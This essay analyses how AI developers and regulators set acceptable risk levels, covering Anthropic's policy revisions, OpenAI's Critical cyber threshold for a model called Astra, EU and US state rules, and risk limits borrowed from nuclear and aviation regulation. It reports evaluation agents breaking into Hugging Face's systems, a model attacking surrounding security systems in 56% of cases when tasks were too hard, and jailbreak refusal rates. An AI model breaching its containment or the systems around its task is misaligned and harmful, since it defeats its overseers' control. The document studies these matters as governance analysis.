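Anthropic describes risk in words, using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its four capability thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. The threshold for novel weapons does refer to events at least as bad as COVID-19. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, users will not become significantly more likely to cause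 a catastrophe. None of the thresholds is specifically about hacking, so the hospital model might not reach any of them.

Anthropic still does more to justify its decisions than simply state that a model is safe. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, and why. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, the danger that models pursue harmful aims of their own, into separate claims that critics can challenge one by one. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". A reader could take that to mean 5% or one in 100,000, and the difference matters when the harm is catastrophic.

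The other three large developers also set their own levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" and has the company's own governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company says it will stop development.

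In August 2025, xAI made it a condition for release that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in tests. This limit is easy to check, but it measures the model's behaviour, not the resulting harm. If criminals sent 1,000 such requests a year and the test result carried over, a model at the limit would answer 50 of them. Those 50 answers could disrupt one hospital or a hundred, depending on what the criminals asked for, which the test can't show.

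### OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's threshold for Critical hacking ability has mattered most so far. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

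On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. OpenAI had reason to be cautious because in July, agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

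On 18 August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring accounts for about 20% of compute overhead. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was acting because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, and not only because of the breach. It had also stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

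On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. In one assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI also announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it could release Astra. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI restricted the most advanced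 hacking functions to a small group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that suspicious tasks sent through the company's programming interface would stop. On 3 September, OpenAI released what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model.

In some ways, OpenAI handled its own threshold well. It defined the Critical level before it had a model that could reach it, and kept the definition when a commercially valuable model did. It told the public within a day of its first conclusion and accepted a delay. This shows that a threshold set by a company can work against that company's commercial interests.

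But the threshold didn't determine whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That depended on what "sufficiently minimize" meant, and the test results don't measure how much risk is left. Suppose an attacker tries ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance that at least one works is about 59%. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI backs up the refusals with separate classifiers and account checks, or higher, because attackers will invent methods the testers didn't think of. Even with the right figure, somebody would still have to decide how many successful attacks the public should accept.

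The blog *AI Lab Watch* had pointed to this gap more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The blog's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replied that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The Astra decision supports this criticism. A company can keep its capability threshold fixed and still loosen its limit by accepting weaker safeguards, without having to announce any change in the rules.

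OpenAI has also changed the rules openly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that, in the same 2025 revision, the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The rewrite it announced in August 2026 may well make the framework stricter, but the people at risk from Astra have no vote on it. The announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November included no new version of the framework.

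Outsiders have since gained more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. This may expose a bad estimate of the 8.5% kind, but OpenAI still decides what estimate is good enough.

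### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Anthropic changed its limit much more openly. Its first policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's pledge to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which helped run the survey discussed earlier. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional pledge to pause.

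Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument, which is still in the current version, is that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

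Version 3.4 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to carrying out the industry-wide part by itself. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or that contributes to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

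The likely case, a close race in which some developers are careless, lies between these. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause. It would also lose the most by pausing then, so a binding promise would have mattered most there.

The argument about rivals is serious. If one of several similar hospital models stays off the market, criminals can use another, and the security staff who would have used the safer model lose out. But the argument also assumes that the pause wouldn't persuade anybody else to slow down, and that the developer's continued presence does enough good to outweigh the risk it adds. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing both. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause.

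Economists usually recommend solving a collective action problem with a rule that binds everybody, and Anthropic agrees. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Anthropic gives the collective action problem as its reason for dropping its own limit, but the same problem is also a reason companies shouldn't set the limit.

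Critics object that Anthropic withdrew a promise when it might soon have had to keep it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new version among his complaints about the company, saying it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. In a long reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, supporting California's safety law and filtering biological information very aggressively. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, welcomed the reply and agreed that these were large sacrifices, but added that other considerations had forced the decision in several cases.

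Amodei's examples show that Anthropic is sometimes willing to give up money for safety. But they don't replace the pledge, which was meant to let outsiders predict what the company would do when its leaders were tempted to continue. People who trust Amodei may not need a pledge, but they can't know who will run the company in five years.

Later events give some support to both sides. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Dropping the pledge hasn't stopped Anthropic from slowing down. But in the same announcement, Amodei called for regulators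 who could block the training, internal use or release of a model if they judged its risks unacceptable, which suggests he doesn't think his own company's discretion is enough.

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and five of the revisions came in 2026. Some increased outside scrutiny. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Others are harder to judge. In July, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

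Legislatures also change their own limits, but they normally have to debate an amendment in public, and voters can punish them for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the people who bear the risk may not learn of a looser limit until it already applies.

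### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone further than the US states in making companies defend their limits. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and they can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way.

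Commitment 4 of that chapter requires signatories to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, use them to determine whether the risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed.

Under Measure 4.1, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must normally define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must describe model capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify how this ensures that the risks are acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty because, for example, testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities or attackers may get around the safeguards.

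The duty to justify goes beyond what Norway requires of its offshore operators. The hospital developer could no longer declare a 10% chance of disaster acceptable without giving reasons, and an official could ask why the $53 million package of safeguards wasn't worth buying. But the Code doesn't define what makes a risk acceptable, so the official would have no agreed standard for judging the answer. Since the Code accepts tiers based on capabilities alone, a company might also comply without mentioning a probability.

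OpenAI's documents show how the requirements work in practice. Its Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for hacking, and the top one has the same conditions as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. The May 2026 version therefore has no hacking tier above Astra, although the Code requires one, so OpenAI would need to write a fourth. Manipulation is another weak point. The Code requires tiers for it and three other risks, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code did at least put manipulation back on the company's list of risks, a year after OpenAI had dropped it from its own framework.

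Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures first, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. This requirement is close to the pause pledge that Anthropic removed from its policy. Commitment 4 makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, although each company still decides what counts as acceptable.

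Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request that a provider comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

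The Commission can therefore overrule a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, which no outsider could do under the Seoul commitments. But it mostly acts after the company has decided, and companies don't need its approval to release a model. To order a recall of the hospital model, it would also need evidence of serious risk, most of which the developer would have.

### State laws and the White House Accord

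California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

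Because of the law's condition about oversight, a shutdown of the country's hospitals might not count as a catastrophic risk if criminals directed the model at every step, however many patients died, but it would count if the model chose its targets and broke in on its own.

SB 53 doesn't set an acceptable level for these risks. A large developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds and safeguards, follow that framework, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must also say how it uses third parties to assess its models, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

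A developer that published an extremely high risk level and kept to it would comply with this part of the law, while one that published a strict level and exceeded it could face a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state enforces. OpenAI keeps two documents and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Calvin accuses Anthropic of starting this pattern with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Developers may also change the enforceable document if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

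New York came closer to setting a risk level. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This standard wasn't numerical, but it would have let a court or regulator reject a company's own view of what was acceptable. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers but won't set a risk level for them.

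Congress could replace these state laws. In October 2026, Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He saw good provisions in it, but objected that it would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. A federal replacement could give the government real power to refuse a release, or power so narrow that the companies would keep control in practice.

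The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not create such a power. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Like the private inspectors in Ball's plan, the auditor would have to use the acceptable level of risk set by the developer.

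The table sets out where each instrument leaves the decision.

| Instrument | Who sets the level | Who checks it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | The company, with outside evaluators if it chooses | Nobody |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes to the policy | Company staff; outside reviewers in some cases | The board |
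| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Management | Safety Advisory Group; outside assessors in a pilot | The board |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 4 | Each company, which must justify its criteria | The company and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the European Commission | The Commission, using its powers under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Each company | The attorney general, for compliance with the company's own framework; no required audit | Nobody, as to the level itself |
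| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Each company | A state office, for compliance; no required audit | Nobody, as to the level itself |
| White House Accord (2026) | Each company | An external auditor and a board committee | Nobody outside the company |

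## Choosing a risk level and deriving a capability threshold from it

OpenAI and Anthropic don't put a number on the risk they accept, but regulators in older industries have had to. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators chose that number in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials, and found three main methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Each method relies on a value judgement that is easy to miss in the final number.

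### Risks that people already accept

People drive cars and live near chemical plants, so their behaviour might reveal how much risk they find acceptable. In the best-known attempt to measure this, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between technology's benefits and harms by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show where that balance lies.

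*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists the conclusions Starr drew from miners' wages and from activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. The public seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The acceptable risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

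Little of this held up when Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with the same data. Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as compensation for danger, although miners would earn something for safe work too. When they subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, risk rose roughly in a straight line with the extra pay. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit across voluntary activities and with about the sixth power across involuntary ones, though the second figure rests on three data points. Doubling the benefit could therefore justify anything from twice to 64 times the risk. The data points were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

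Otway and Cohen also doubted that people's behaviour shows they approve of the risks involved. Car use in the US grew about sevenfold while disposable incomes grew about fourfold, so people may have taken up driving because they could afford it, whether or not they thought it safe enough.

Psychologists later asked people directly. In a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were unacceptably high, and the risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits. But the risk they said they would accept rose with the benefits. They apparently agreed with Starr that a bigger benefit can justify a bigger risk, but they didn't think society had struck the right balance.

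Seventy-six members of one organisation don't represent the public, but their answers show that this method relies on the value judgement that people accept any risk they put up with. A patient who goes to the only hospital in town hasn't approved its network security. Trial and error is also a poor way to find the acceptable risk of a catastrophe, because a single error may cause unacceptable harm.

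### Limits from other industries

Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It finds that in all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk level and companies must show that they meet it.

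Some limits cap one person's yearly chance of dying, while others, called societal limits, cap the chance that a single accident kills many people. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* finds that the countries it compared agree on a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of death a year for a member of the public near a hazardous plant. It justifies this limit by comparing it with the death rate of Danish girls aged six to 12, which is the lowest in the country at just under one in 10,000 a year. A plant at the limit would add about 1% to their risk, which the agency considers low enough.

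Regulators' agreement on a limit is less reassuring if they mostly copy each other, because ten regulators with the same limit may then reflect only one independent judgement.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
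| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| Hazardous plants in several European countries | Death of an individual nearby | 1 in a million per year | Danish Environmental Protection Agency |

Societal limits vary much more. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference. A regulator that wants to copy an existing limit therefore still has to choose which one.

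A single formula can set the acceptable probability for accidents of different sizes. The Dutch nuclear industry's rule, for example, allows a probability of 10^-5/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people.

| N | Deaths | Highest probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10^-5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^-7 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10^-9 | 0.000001 |

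If the rule divided by N instead of N², every row would allow the same number of expected deaths. Because it divides by N², it allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 1,000 people as from accidents that kill 10. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency gives reasons for treating large accidents as worse: they can overwhelm the emergency services and devastate a small community. It admits that none of these reasons supports a square in particular. Others think officials should simply save as many lives as possible. On that view, a thousand deaths are equally bad whether they happen all at once or one at a time.

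Applying the Dutch rule to human extinction, with eight billion deaths, would give a limit of about 10^-23 a year. Nobody could ever show that a technology met it. The rule was reasonable for power stations, but it is probably not useful for harm on that scale.

Copying a limit also means copying its unit. At the US aviation limit of one failure per billion flight hours, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have a failure about once every 20 years. The same rate per conversation would mean one catastrophe a day for an AI service that handled a billion conversations a day. The limit needs a unit that makes sense for AI, such as a year of availability, either for one model or for all models together.

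This method relies on the value judgement that the two activities are alike in the ways that matter morally. People near a power station may get electricity and jobs from it, and they can at least find out that it is there. But a patient whose hospital loses its network to a criminal on another continent may have had no dealings with the AI developer.

### Costs and benefits

Few regulators seem to have used a systematic cost-benefit analysis to set an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think one may be necessary for AI, because AI may offer benefits that no other industry can match.

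Such an analysis needs a price for a small risk of death, which economists often estimate from wages. In an example from The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, American workers earn an average of $61 more a year if they face an additional one-in-100,000 risk of a fatal accident. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million per life. Regulators who use this figure can fairly say that they are pricing small reductions in risk, not any particular person's life.

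But the worker receives the $61, while other people exposed to a risk may get nothing. Applying the figure to them relies on an unstated judgement that the price one person accepts for a risk is also the right price for imposing it on someone else. Wages are also a noisy measure of what people think of danger. Otway and Cohen noticed that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones even though they had fewer accidents.

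Putting a price on the benefits is even harder. Maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may not appear in anyone's revenue. Attacks prevented because hospital security staff used a model to fix a flaw may not appear there either.

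Technical advice can narrow these choices but can't settle them. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), written for a company that assesses industrial risks, similarly says that all numerical limits express an organisation's own judgement about what is acceptable.

### As low as reasonably practicable

UK nuclear regulation uses two risk limits rather than relying on one number. When a risk falls between them, operators must keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that comes from a 1974 law on health and safety at work. The UK's Health and Safety Executive published HSE (1988), on the risks of nuclear power, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended in his report on the Sizewell B power station inquiry that it issue guidelines on tolerable risk.

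Within the band, an operator may stop adding safeguards only when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is a cost-benefit test weighted in favour of safety, but it is unclear how heavily. UKOPA (2025) notes in its guidance on pipelines that the official guidelines always require gross disproportion without defining "gross".

The earlier table of safety spending shows why the definition of "grossly disproportionate" matters. Going from the $53 million package to the $76 million one costs $23 million and reduces the expected loss by $9 million. The extra safeguards cost about 2.6 times what they save, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them. The ALARP rule would also reject them if costs become grossly disproportionate at twice the savings, but would require the developer to buy them if the threshold is three times the savings.

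The official guidelines suggest looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. That may be sensible for a pipeline, but in AI it would mean judging three or four rival developers by each other's practices.

Critics have called the rule vague and said it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Its advantage is that a company that meets the limit must still explain why it didn't do more. Behrens and Özcan add that the UK regulator must judge each case individually, so the rule needs a regulator with enough staff and expertise to challenge the explanation.

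### Turning a risk level into a capability threshold

To apply an acceptable risk level, someone testing a model needs to know which test result is too high. Koessler and colleagues propose that the company or regulator set the acceptable risk level, build a risk model, and then look for the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that level. That capability becomes the threshold, and the risk model can also help identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

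Whoever sets the level must also decide which scenarios and what period it covers. A period of 12 months suits a company's planning, but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A level that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. For rocket launches, the US used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: debris, toxic releases and blast. It replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which is about the sum of the old limits.

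Deriving capability thresholds from a chosen risk level is useful even when the estimates are rough. A company that writes down its acceptable level in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also use the same level for hacking and biological weapons, whereas thresholds set separately may allow far more risk in one field than in the other.

Here is the derivation for a model that criminals could use to shut down hospitals across a country. All the inputs are invented.

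| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Success rate | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share of successful attacks that kill at least 1,000 people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacks per year that kill at least 1,000 people | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

The model adds 0.0001 such attacks a year, or 10^-4, which is one every 10,000 years. In general, if A is the number of attempts, d the rise in the success rate and q the share of successes that kill at least 1,000 people, then

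added risk = A × d × q.

Suppose that the acceptable level is 10^-6 a year, which is the loosest societal limit that Koessler and colleagues report for 1,000 deaths. The largest acceptable rise is then

d = 10^-6 / (200 × 0.001) = 0.000005,

or 0.0005 percentage points. The success rate may go from 0.10% to 0.1005%, and the model raises it a hundred times too much.

No realistic evaluation could detect such a small rise directly. To meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), testers would need to simulate about 630 million attacks with the model and as many without it. Detecting even the full rise to 0.15% would take about 78,000 of each.

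Testers would therefore use easier tasks and infer the effect on real attacks. For example, a test might have 200 hacking tasks, of which existing tools solve 40 and the new model solves 140. If every 20 additional tasks solved raised the success rate of real attacks by 0.01 percentage points, the model's 100 additional tasks would raise it by 0.05 points, which matches the numbers above. A rise of 0.0005 points would then correspond to one additional task, so the threshold would be 41 tasks. But the score of a system with a 20% chance of solving each task would typically vary by five or six tasks from one run to the next by chance.

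### What a capability threshold can promise

A developer in this position can't honestly say that its test shows the risk is below 10^-6. It could set the threshold at 50 tasks, which is meaningfully different from 40, but a model just below that threshold would add a risk of nearly 10^-5, or almost ten times the limit. A threshold of 140 tasks would allow an added risk of up to 10^-4.

Anyone who knows a company's capability threshold and risk model can also work backwards to estimate how much risk the threshold allows. When a company says that its threshold keeps risk acceptable, outsiders should ask for that estimate. If the company can't supply one, the claim may still be a sensible expert judgement, but nobody has derived it from an acceptable level of risk.

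Safeguards can close the gap from 10^-4 to 10^-6 if they prevent 99% of the additional successful attacks. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks. If safeguards prevented the same share of attacks, which is a big assumption, the remaining risk would be 8.5 × 10^-6, or 8.5 times the limit.

The developer could also argue that criminals will make two attempts a year instead of 200, which would bring the risk down to 10^-6 without any change to the model. That may be true, but no test of the model can show it, so the claim that the threshold is safe would depend on a forecast of how often criminals will try.

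Or the developer could say that 10^-6 is the wrong limit. Other criteria give very different results for the same model. The table assumes that each of the worst attacks kills exactly 1,000 people, with the deaths spread evenly over a country of 70 million.

| Criterion | The model's added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million a year for each individual | About 1 in 700 million | Far below the limit |
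| One expected death every ten years | One expected death every ten years | Just meets the limit |
| 10^-6 a year for 1,000 deaths | 10^-4 | 100 times too high |
| Dutch nuclear rule: 10^-9 a year for 1,000 deaths | 10^-4 | 100,000 times too high |

At $6.1 million per life, a cost-benefit analysis would value the expected deaths at $610,000 a year, and a model would pass if its benefits to hospitals were worth more than that. The choice between criteria therefore matters more here than any plausible improvement in testing, and regulators or economists actually use all of them.

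One can reasonably argue for a looser societal limit. The Dutch rule was written for nuclear installations, and a country may have many hazardous plants but only a few frontier models, each of which could benefit far more people than one plant does. But those models can also do harm anywhere in the world. A developer that wants a limit of 10^-4 should state and defend it, rather than leave outsiders to infer it from the developer's calculations.

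### How far off the estimates could be

Real inputs would be much less certain than the invented ones. Suppose an analyst gives the following ranges, again made up.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Rise in success rate (percentage points) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Share of successes that kill at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
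| Added risk per year | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 |

The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, and the lowest just meets the limit. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. Assuming each range is equally likely to contain the true value, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 6 × 10^-6 to 2 × 10^-3, all above the limit. But the errors may not be independent, because an analyst who overestimates how determined the attackers are will probably overestimate both the number of attempts and the number of deaths.

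Researchers have begun to adapt better methods from other industries. Ziosi and colleagues point to two 2025 proposals based on practice in nuclear power and aviation, one for systematically identifying and analysing AI risks and one for managing them from start to finish. However, they describe the use of such methods in frontier AI as comparatively limited. The methods can make an estimate easier to check, but they don't supply the missing facts about attackers.

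Koessler and colleagues explain why those facts are hard to get. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences, so neither could fill in the table above alone.

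One suggestion is to divide a risk into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the pathogen, magnifying it, formulating it and releasing it. Companies have an incentive to steer the total towards a convenient answer, and dividing the work makes that harder for anyone to do. It doesn't remove ordinary error, however. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

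Even in industries with much more data than AI, analysts can assign different levels of risk to the same type of plant, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes. The Netherlands responded by prescribing the method, the failure rates and even the software, because it considered comparable results more important than correct ones. As a result, a plant with extra safety measures gets the same estimate as one without them, so owners have less reason to install them. In the UK, a central authority does the calculations and can take each site's safeguards into account. The British approach seems better for AI, where safeguards differ a lot between developers and strongly affect the risk, but it would require a public body with access to the models.

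### Why risk levels should inform decisions

Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk levels to inform, but not determine, where a company sets a capability threshold and whether it releases a particular model. Exceeding the level could trigger a requirement for more thorough tests rather than an automatic ban. Alternatively, the company could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

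When a company sets a capability threshold, it would also consider expert judgement and safe design principles, such as several independent layers of defence. It might keep a threshold that appears to allow too much risk because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate.

It is sensible not to apply the acceptable risk level as a strict rule while the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If the limit were 10^-6, a strict rule would stop a release with an estimated risk of 1.1 × 10^-6 and permit one at 0.9 × 10^-6, although the analyst couldn't tell the two apart. Rough estimates can still settle some cases. If even the highest plausible estimate were 10^-9, the developer wouldn't need a more precise one.

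A number that only informs a decision is easy to ignore. A company could dismiss every estimate above its limit as unreliable while accepting every estimate below it. To prevent this, the company could be required to publish its reasons whenever it goes ahead despite an estimate above the limit, and to hold estimates below the limit to the same standard of reliability. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk levels now, and would give those levels more weight as estimates improve.

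### The baseline for marginal risk

The worked example had to use marginal risk because the probability that attackers cause a disaster is 2 × 10^-4 a year even without the model. A limit of 10^-6 on total risk would therefore rule out even a model that added no risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI creates, such as systems that escape human control. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

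They also warn that the right baseline is often unclear. Suppose attackers would succeed 0.15% of the time with the developer's new model, compared with 0.12% with its previous model and 0.14% with the best rival model on the market. The developer expects another company to release a model within months that would also raise the rate to 0.15%.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Added risk per year |
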